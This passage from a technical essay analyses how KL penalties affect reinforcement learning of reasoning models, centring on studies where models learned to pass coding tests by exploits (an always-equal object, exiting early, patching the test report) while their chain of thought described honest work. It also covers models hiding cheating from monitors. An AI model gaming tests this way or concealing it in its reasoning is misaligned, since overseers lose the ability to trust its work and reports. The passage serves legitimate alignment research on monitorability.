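where r_t is any reward for the token itself and V is the reward still to be expected from that point, net of the KL penalty. In the middle of a solution r_t is zero, so the log-ratio measures how much the token improved the prospects. In the example with the brackets, the filtered model's log-ratio is ln(0.95/0.857) = 0.10 for the right sign and ln(0.02/0.857) = −3.76 for the wrong one. That is exactly what a process supervisor should report.

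The same equation is a problem for the idea that the KL penalty supervises reasoning. The penalty subtracts β times this log-ratio, so for an ideal policy it cancels exactly the value that each token added and rewards tokens that lowered the value. The step-level information in the log-ratio comes from the reward, and the penalty counteracts it.

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the scores with a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer. They changed the salary to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position, then computed the log-ratios with a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained by DPO. The altered words stood out, while the scores of the other words barely changed. This is encouraging, but a few hand-picked summaries don't establish how reliably the method finds errors, and these were errors of fact rather than of reasoning.

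Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, tested the idea on mathematics. They first prove a more general identity. Define a response's reward as β times its total log-ratio. Then the log-ratios of its first t tokens, added up and multiplied by β, equal

$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta} \mid y_{\le t}\right]$$

which is a kind of average of the rewards that π_φ would give to the reference's possible continuations. The proof takes one line, since the reference's probabilities cancel and those of π_φ sum to 1. But the identity holds for any two language models, trained or untrained, so it can't by itself make the scores track correctness. Training on outcomes has to do that.

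For training, they labelled eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems as right or wrong. They then used the resulting scores to choose the best of many solutions to competition problems. The scores outperformed their version of Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by sampling continuations from it, with less than 1/38 of its training data. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels didn't improve the results further. Leaving out the reference model when scoring reduced accuracy little or not at all, at least when π_φ came from a model that had already been through preference training. So the scores' usefulness evidently didn't depend on comparison with the reference.

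Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, turned this into a reinforcement learning method called PRIME. The policy, the scoring model π_φ and the reference all start as the same fine-tuned model, so the two probabilities in the ratio are equal and every token's score is zero at first. The policy writes four responses to each problem, a program checks the answers, and PRIME updates the scoring model to give correct responses a higher total score than wrong ones. PRIME then combines the token scores with the outcome reward to compute the policy's advantages.

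PRIME needed 40% of the steps to reach the training reward of an otherwise similar method that used only outcomes, and its final training reward was 6.9% higher. After 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for the outcome-only method. Each PRIME step took 680 seconds, compared with 531. In a comparison over 800 steps, Cui and colleagues report an improvement of 3.7%.

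Two details suggest that the information comes from the outcomes used to train the scoring model rather than from the reference. First, the scoring model had to keep learning from new outcomes. A version trained on 500,000 extra examples and then frozen began with high accuracy, but became steadily worse at telling right responses from wrong ones as the policy changed. Second, the choice of reference hardly mattered, since using the latest policy instead of the original model led to similar rewards. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) also uses the previous policy as its reference when it scores an agent's actions.

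Cui and colleagues set the coefficient of the ordinary KL penalty to zero in all their experiments, so PRIME gives feedback on each token without keeping the policy's language close to the reference's. Its success is therefore not evidence that a KL penalty supervises reasoning.

### Which tokens training changes

If outcome training mostly changed style, a KL penalty would mostly restrain style. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, examines what training changes, using responses to AIME problems from two trained versions of Qwen2.5-32B. At every token, it compares the trained version's prediction with the original model's. One version was trained with DAPO and the other with SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe based on GRPO.

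The predictions were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. The team links DAPO's more widespread changes to its looser clipping and lack of a KL penalty. The comparison doesn't isolate either cause, but tighter clipping alone made the changes sparser in a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model. Supervised fine-tuning changed predictions at far more positions than either recipe did.

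The team tested whether the changed positions mattered by letting one model write and swapping in the other model's chosen token wherever their predictions differed by more than a threshold. The counts below exclude swaps where both models chose the same token.

| Main writer | Tokens from | Swaps per response | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% |
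| SimpleRL | Original model | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| Original model | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% |
| DAPO | Original model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |

A few per cent of the tokens account for nearly all of the gain. This agrees with Vassoyan and colleagues' finding of critical tokens in addition problems, but here the important tokens are not the ones a reader would expect. Numerals, operators and the fixed parts of mathematical expressions were mostly unchanged. The changed positions often held common function words, terms used in reasoning and pieces of equations. The same word could be decisive in one place and irrelevant in another, and "the" was among the most frequent tokens at changed positions even though most of its occurrences were unchanged.

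The swapped tokens were mostly plausible in context, and a reader would often have called them interchangeable, yet they sent the solution in a different direction. This means we can't reliably sort tokens into style and reasoning by looking at them. For example, the choice between "so" and "now" may look like a matter of wording but still determine whether the next line is a calculation or a check.

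Some of the gain may come from changes in answer format and in when the model stops. Predictions differed most near the start of responses, and the difference rose again slightly at the end, where the team suspects these changes occur. Learning to stop explained much of the smaller Qwen model's improvement in Sullivan and Koller's study, and it could explain part of the gain here. But accuracy rose gradually as the team allowed more swaps, beginning with the first few tokens of a response, which suggests that early choices of direction matter too.

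The KL penalty is largest at the changed positions, so it does affect decisions, contrary to the simplest version of the style-only view. But those changes made the model more accurate, and the penalty pulls them back towards the original. The changes were also modest. Where the predictions differed clearly, the trained model's top choice was already among the original model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. A penalty can be small for such changes and still be large for a symbol the reference model would almost never produce.

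The same team's *FIPO* (2026) uses log-ratios between the current policy and the one that wrote the response to assign credit to tokens. It adjusts each token's advantage based on the sum of the log-ratios of the tokens that follow it. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME peaked at 58%, compared with 50% for DAPO, and the average chain of thought grew from about 4,000 tokens to more than 10,000. As with PRIME, the checked answers provide the information about what is correct.

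### Problems unlike anything in the training text

A reference model can identify a non sequitur only if it can predict well what should come next. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a model that imitates people is least likely to predict well in unfamiliar situations, and that a KL penalty towards it therefore constrains behaviour weakly there.

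The reference model only imitates the people it learned from, so a policy can stay close to the reference without staying close to them. Suppose careful people would never take a certain step, but the reference gives it a probability of one in a thousand. A policy that matches the reference exactly has zero KL divergence from it, but its divergence from those people is infinite because it sometimes takes the step and they never do.

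The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives simpler ones more weight. For any hypothesis that fits the data so far, there is a second on which people behave the same way until some event that has never happened, and then do whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the data equally well. The second needs a slightly longer program, and each extra bit halves its weight, so with 20 extra bits it has about a millionth of the weight of the first. A policy that waits for the event and then pursues reward would have a total divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats, however long it carried on.

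More data helps surprisingly little, because it rules out only events that have already occurred, and the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows extremely slowly. But the bound can be loose. A program that describes the event, the reward and a search for the best policy might need 1,000 extra bits rather than 20, which would allow a KL divergence of up to 693 nats. At β = 0.04, the penalty would be about 28, far more than the reward for one correct answer, though an agent that earns rewards over a long period could earn enough to offset it.

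Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with a language model, Mixtral. Their agent wrote the teacher's side of a conversation in place of Mixtral, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A classifier scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent received that score as its reward. They capped the agent's divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

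With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. The agent used most of its budget in the first few turns. By then silence was the pattern of the conversation, so Mixtral itself predicted more of it. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

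A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the reference would produce in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond to a remark such as "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from the reference model's imitation of it.

They acknowledge that their theorem is about an unrealistic algorithm and that the experiment confirms only parts of the argument. The experiment also had no chain of thought, and its reward was much easier to exploit than one based on a checked answer. The argument still carries over to reasoning in one respect. Most of the penalty falls on the first surprising choice, as when a model switches to Spanish, so a run of bad arguments could add little once it has begun. The reference is also less certain which step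 is right on a hard, unfamiliar problem, so a bad step there tends to be less improbable and to add less to the penalty. So if the reference supervises reasoning at all, it does so best on easy, familiar problems, where people need the least help.

Their proposed remedy is a more cautious reference. It would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about people's behaviour assigns to it, and ask for help when these probabilities add up to too little. If the true hypothesis is among those considered, a policy that stays close to this reference stays at least as close to people's actual behaviour. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such a reference, and it would probably penalize correct reasoning in unfamiliar notation even more.

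### An experiment to separate the two views

One could test how much the reference contributes by using one that has the usual style but can't distinguish valid steps from invalid ones. The test would fine-tune two copies of the same model on worked algebra solutions. The competent copy would train on correct solutions, and the scrambled copy on the same solutions with the signs and numbers in the steps replaced at random. The scrambled copy would then learn the same wording but assign a correct sign no higher probability than a wrong one.

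The next step is to train the original model on final answers three times, once with a penalty toward the competent copy, once with a penalty toward the scrambled copy, and once with no penalty. The questions should have yes-or-no answers, such as whether x is greater than 4, so that a faulty derivation often earns the reward. Both references should stay frozen, and β should be high enough to have a clear effect. Applying the penalty only to words, not numbers, would be simpler, but *Sparse but Critical* suggests that many of the decisions are made at ordinary words.

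The main measurement would be the share of correct answers that depend on a wrong step, compared between checkpoints with similar accuracy. A program could check each line of standard algebra, and people would have to judge the other steps. A different group of readers would rate how easy the solutions are to follow.

The theory predicts a large difference between the two copies. Suppose a right sign leads to the correct answer 95% of the time and a wrong one 50% of the time. If the competent copy writes the right sign 90% of the time, the ideal policy has a wrong sign in 5.5% of its correct solutions. With the scrambled copy, whose signs are random, the figure is 34%. Real training may not come close to either figure. The run without a penalty matters because the scrambled copy would pull good steps towards chance. If the reference supervises only style, both penalties should make the solutions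 easier to read, and the competent copy should leave as many hidden errors as no penalty at all. If it also supervises reasoning, the run with the competent copy should have fewer hidden errors than either of the others.

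## How the penalty can make readable reasoning less faithful

A reference model told not to cheat will usually write about solving the problem honestly. If training then teaches the policy to cheat, a penalty for departing from the reference also discourages the policy from writing about the cheating. UK AISI found evidence of this in June 2026. Models trained with a KL penalty learned to exploit faulty tests while their reasoning described an honest attempt.

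### Exploits that the reasoning leaves out

The effect first appeared in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which Golechha, Black and Bloom published in March 2026. They were using open models to reproduce Anthropic's finding that models that learn to exploit tests can then misbehave in unrelated situations. They noticed the unfaithful reasoning while reading transcripts by hand.

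The models wrote programs to solve competition problems, which were then checked by a set of tests. The researchers chose problems that the models solved less than 2% of the time, and left open three ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit with a success code before the tests checked anything, or add a configuration file that changed the test report to "passed". The researchers described these exploits in the system prompt and asked the models not to use them. The models earned 4 points for passing the tests and 1 point for putting their reasoning between the right tags, regardless of what the reasoning said.

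Training used DAPO, and some runs added a KL penalty like GRPO's to the loss, with a β of 0.02. The KL term made up about 2-3% of the total loss in those runs. A language model then judged whether each chain of thought matched the program that followed it. Using an exploit without mentioning it counted as unfaithful, as did planning one without using it.

In the June study, researchers trained Olmo-3-32b with three random seeds, with and without the penalty. The models learned the exploits either way, but their reasoning openly discussed the exploits without the penalty and was consistently less faithful with it. The researchers also trained Qwen-2.5-32b with one seed, and about 70% of its reasoning was unfaithful even without the penalty, compared with nearly 100% with it. The March post had reported the same pattern in a pair of runs with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, although the system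 prompt required the reasoning to match the output.

In a typical unfaithful response, the model works through an algorithm for the problem and then submits a program that contains an exploit. A person could understand every line of the reasoning without realizing that the model was about to cheat.

### How the penalty could remove the admission

On problems this hard, an exploit is almost the only way to earn the main reward. If the model writes a plan to use one before writing the program, training reinforces both. But each exploit takes only a few lines of code, and the same lines work on every problem. Once the model can write them without a plan, responses that mention the exploit earn no more than responses that don't, so the reward has little net effect on whether the model mentions it.

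The reference model rarely generates text that announces an exploit the prompt forbids, so the words of such an announcement have large log-ratios. The penalty's push against these words doesn't cancel out, and training gradually replaces them with ordinary talk about solving the problem. The exploit also departs from the reference model, but the reward preserves it. This is how a term that makes up 2-3% of the loss could have such a large effect on what the reasoning mentions.

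UK AISI set out what they expect under different conditions:

| Exploit available | Needs written reasoning | KL penalty | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not applicable | With or without | Honest attempts, faithful reasoning |
| Yes | Yes | With or without | Exploits, with reasoning that describes them |
| Yes | No | With | Exploits that the reasoning doesn't mention |
| Yes | No | Without | Exploits, usually with faithful reasoning, though it can drift |

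The earlier formula for the ideal policy complicates this account, as the following calculation, which is not UK AISI's, shows. Suppose the reference announces an exploit in one response out of 1,000 and then uses it half the time, but uses an exploit only once in 100,000 times after ordinary reasoning. A policy that always exploits the tests would diverge from the reference by ln 1,000 + ln 2 = 7.6 nats if it did so openly, and by 11.5 nats if it did so silently. The ideal policy keeps the reference's odds between equally rewarded responses, which here are 50 to 1, so about 98% of its exploits would be open. In this case the theory predicts that the penalty favours open exploits over silent ones.

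GRPO's penalty can have the opposite effect because it is in the loss, where each token is penalized only for its own divergence from the reference. Training makes the words that announce an exploit less likely because they are unusual. It doesn't do the same to the ordinary words that replace them, even though those words make the exploit that follows far less likely under the reference. Putting the penalty in the reward would correct this and might make the reasoning more faithful. It wouldn't help if the reference used exploits silently more often than openly, because the optimal policy would then do the same.

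UK AISI also measured how much of the divergence came from the reasoning and how much from the program. Relative to the program, the reasoning contributed much less in runs where it was unfaithful than in runs where an extra reward had made it faithful. That fits their account but is weak evidence for the cause, because ordinary problem-solving language is close to the reference model's output whatever led the trained model to write it.

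### Other explanations for the silence

The starting model may have a strong habit of describing honest work, with or without a penalty. This could partly explain Qwen's results, and UK AISI suspect that its developers had fine-tuned it on correct reasoning about similar problems. It doesn't explain Olmo's, because Olmo's reasoning was faithful without a penalty.

Another possibility is that the models memorised the three exploits and produced them by reflex. UK AISI reject this as the main cause, because Olmo had the same three exploits available in the runs without a penalty and still mentioned them. That shows only that memorisation isn't enough by itself. Their own account also requires that a model can produce the exploits without written reasoning. A commenter on the March post tested this by deleting the entire chain of thought from one released model's responses and letting the model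 continue. All 20 samples still used an exploit, but the model now failed badly at the problem itself, so the reasoning had been helping with the honest part of the program and not with the exploit.

A model might also plan the exploit in its internal activations without writing the plan down, which is hard to tell apart from memorisation. UK AISI would expect a model that reasons about exploits internally to misbehave more widely, but the models with unfaithful reasoning showed little sign of that. UK AISI thinks the penalty most likely suppressed descriptions of the exploits that the models would otherwise have written.

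However, models can also leave exploits out of their reasoning when there is no penalty. In one set of runs in the March post, the researchers first trained models on invented documents about the exploits. Olmo-32B then exploited the tests without mentioning it, apparently with β at zero. The evidence is a simple keyword search, which can miss an indirect admission and can also count "I could call sys.exit(0), but I shouldn't" as an admission.

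Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two larger models on a wider range of exploitable coding tasks with no KL penalty. They didn't tell the models about the exploits. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. Kimi K2.5 cheated too, most often by writing the expected outputs directly into its program, but the researchers never saw it write that it was going to cheat. A slight length penalty may have discouraged both models from writing more than they needed. So a model can leave its cheating unstated even without a KL penalty, and Olmo remains the only clear case in which removing the penalty made the reasoning faithful.

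### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to train without the penalty, but that gives up whatever protection it offers against strange language. UK AISI tried applying the penalty to the program but not the reasoning, which roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. But this does nothing directly to keep the reasoning in ordinary language, so a developer who wanted the penalty for legibility would lose most of the benefit.

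The penalty on the reasoning is probably not the whole cause, since removing it should then have had a larger effect. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways that training on outputs alone can change the reasoning, which might explain why some unfaithfulness would remain. First, a model that learns to make its outputs look safe may also learn to make its reasoning look safe. Second, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces the two together. The first could apply here, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the program, so training that keeps the program close to the reference may also affect the reasoning. The second seems less relevant, because the reference would assign a higher probability to an exploit after a stated plan to use it.

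Rewarding faithfulness worked much better. UK AISI kept the KL penalty, gave 4 points for passing the tests, and subtracted 0.5 whenever the judge found the reasoning unfaithful. The reasoning became almost entirely faithful. DAPO's scaling of rewards magnifies this small deduction, as it would a slight length penalty. If every response in a group uses an exploit and half of them admit it, those that admit it get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1, while the KL term at β = 0.02 pushes down a token with a strength of at most 0.02.

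The same judge supplied the reward and measured the result, so the model may have learned to satisfy that particular judge. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found in 2025 that heavy training against a monitor can teach a model to hide its misbehaviour. For example, in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) took away a small model's reward whenever a monitor that read its reasoning and code flagged a response as cheating. The share of passing responses whose code matched their reasoning fell from 96.8% to 32.2%. In one response, the model loaded stored test cases and described this as "preheating" a cache.

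That monitor penalised the model for revealing an exploit, whereas UK AISI's judge penalised it for concealing one. But a model could still learn to write a stock admission that the judge accepts, or to admit a minor exploit and leave out a worse one. UK AISI are unsure whether such a reward is safe to optimise.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, train without a judge. They sample several responses to each prompt and reward each chain of thought according to how much more likely it makes its own output than the other chains do on average. This reward trains only the reasoning. A separate limit on divergence from the reference model applies only to the output, given the preceding reasoning, so the model can't freely attach new meanings to familiar words.

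The method was tried on a model that had learned to cheat on tests and hide it from a monitor. After this training, a monitor reading the reasoning caught 37.4% of the cheating, up from 1.4%, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the limit on divergence, the monitor caught 54.5%, but false alarms rose to 20.1%. Rewarding longer reasoning brought detection to only 3.9%, so extra length explains little of the gain.

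The method might do less for a model like UK AISI's, which uses the same few exploits on every problem. If all the responses to a prompt contain the same exploit, a chain that mentions it makes the output hardly more likely than the other chains do, so the reward for mentioning it is close to zero. The method would probably work best early in training, when only some responses use an exploit.

### Candid cheating and wider misalignment

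UK AISI also tested the trained models for misbehaviour outside the coding problems, such as interfering with monitoring or framing a colleague. Models whose reasoning openly described the exploits had about three times the misalignment rate of those whose reasoning did not. The rates can be low and can vary between tests. In Golechha and colleagues' March post, an Olmo-32B model trained without a penalty scored 6.4% for misalignment overall, with 27% on framing a colleague and 1.2% on a set of general questions.

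The researchers suggest that repeatedly reasoning about cheating may make it part of a model's character, whereas a model that cheats without such reasoning has only memorised a trick. The models trained with both the KL penalty and the faithfulness reward also had the higher rate, which counts against the simpler explanation that the penalty kept the whole model closer to its better-behaved starting point.

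According to the March post, the tests could also underestimate misalignment in models that don't state their aims. A model that is open about cheating also doesn't always misbehave more widely. Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misbehaviour in GPT-OSS-120b, although it often wrote "let's cheat", even when they tried to induce such misbehaviour by telling the model during training that exploiting tests was a sign of a broken, misaligned model.

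If UK AISI's result holds more generally, a KL penalty could make it harder to notice that a model is still exploiting its coding tests, because its reasoning would look honest and it would score lower on misalignment evaluations. Developers would then have to find the exploits by examining the model's programs.

### How far the result is likely to extend

No one outside UK AISI seems to have repeated the comparison of faithfulness with and without the penalty. UK AISI's evidence comes from two model families, and the Qwen result comes from a single seed. It doesn't report checking the judge against human labels. Judging can be difficult because some models describe an exploit indirectly or in an unexpected place. UK AISI found that GPT-OSS models had learned to write two consecutive reasoning passages and described the exploits in only one of them.

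The three exploits are short, they work on every problem, and the prompt explains them. An exploit that required the model to study an unfamiliar test system would probably need written reasoning, so training on the reward would tend to keep the plan in the text. UK AISI therefore checked how often other models could find known exploits without reasoning first. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini almost always found them in several sets of test tasks. This suggests that many exploits are simple enough for the proposed mechanism to apply, although known exploits may be easier than those in a real training run.

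The choice of tasks could also change the result. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* that whether reasoning becomes more monitorable early in outcome training depends strongly on the training data. A result from one kind of programming problem may not hold for mathematics or for long tasks that use tools.

Lu and colleagues provide a partial check on this result. They trained Qwen3-4B on coding tasks with exploitable tests, once with β at 0.05 and once without a penalty. The penalty delayed the surge in exploits from step 72 to step 83, but in the last ten steps the model exploited the tests in about 67% of responses, compared with 66% without it. These are also single-seed runs, but they are consistent with UK AISI's finding that a moderate KL penalty doesn't stop a model from learning exploits. Repairing the tests during training cut exploits to almost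 nothing. In those runs, the reasoning matched the code in over 99.9% of passing responses, though by then there were few exploits to conceal.

UK AISI didn't measure legibility in the June study. The March post tracked gibberish in the two 7-billion-parameter runs, which doesn't test how easily people can follow the reasoning. The experiments therefore don't show how much, if at all, the penalty improved readability while making the reasoning less faithful. It is also unclear how often the necessary conditions occur together in commercial training. Developers may filter out tasks with simple exploits, and their models may start out more faithful than Olmo or Qwen.

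### Whether a KL penalty counts as training the reasoning

OpenAI has a policy against directly grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, because a model could learn to write misleading reasoning to get a better grade. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses that the company did this by mistake in some training runs, including runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for similar mistakes.

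UK AISI argue that a KL penalty also optimises the chain of thought, even though no grader reads it, because the penalty adds a term for every reasoning token. They treat these terms as an implicit reward, and conclude that a company claiming not to optimise its models' reasoning should disclose them.

A framework by Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind divides the reward into one part for the output and another for the chain of thought. The two parts conflict when a chain of thought that scores well can't describe the computation needed for a high-scoring output. The framework predicts that such conflict leads to unfaithful or obscure reasoning. A KL penalty causes little conflict when a model solves a problem honestly, because the reference model's usual language can describe what the model is doing. But the reference model would rarely write an accurate description of a forbidden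 exploit, so the penalty discourages a model that uses one from describing it accurately.

The conflict therefore depends on the reference model as well as the penalty. A reference fine-tuned on candid accounts of exploits would rarely use one without mentioning it, so a penalty toward that reference might protect faithfulness. But the reference might also use exploits more often, which would weaken the penalty on them. The prompt matters too, because the reference receives the same instructions as the policy. If the prompt allowed exploits, the reference would probably mention them more often, and the penalty would suppress those mentions less. The March post describes six runs at β = 0.02 that differed in whether the prompt forbade or encouraged exploits, so comparing the faithfulness of their reasoning would test this with fairly little work.

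The comparison with a reward is less exact than UK AISI suggest. It holds for the average value of the objective, but Liu and colleagues showed that a penalty in the loss changes the model differently from one in the reward. UK AISI's broader point doesn't depend on an exact equivalence, since either form acts on the reasoning tokens. But on this definition, length penalties and terms that encourage varied wording also optimise the reasoning, so a developer's yes or no about whether it optimises the reasoning wouldn't reveal much. An outsider would need to know the coefficient, the reference model and which tokens the penalty covers.

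UK AISI point out that on-policy distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's token probabilities, applies similar pressure. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* uses reverse KL as the loss and likens the method to a process reward model that scores every step of the student's reasoning. The pressure can be much stronger than that from a small KL penalty, as in the final stage of GLM-5's training.

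UK AISI haven't tested whether distillation makes reasoning less faithful, and a strong push towards the teacher doesn't necessarily do so. In pure distillation, no separate reward reinforces exploits. If the teacher neither uses exploits nor writes about them, training discourages the student from doing either. The risk is greater when developers combine distillation with a reward that exploits can still earn, because the student may then learn from the teacher not to mention exploits while continuing to use them. A teacher that already uses exploits without mentioning them could also teach the student to do the same.
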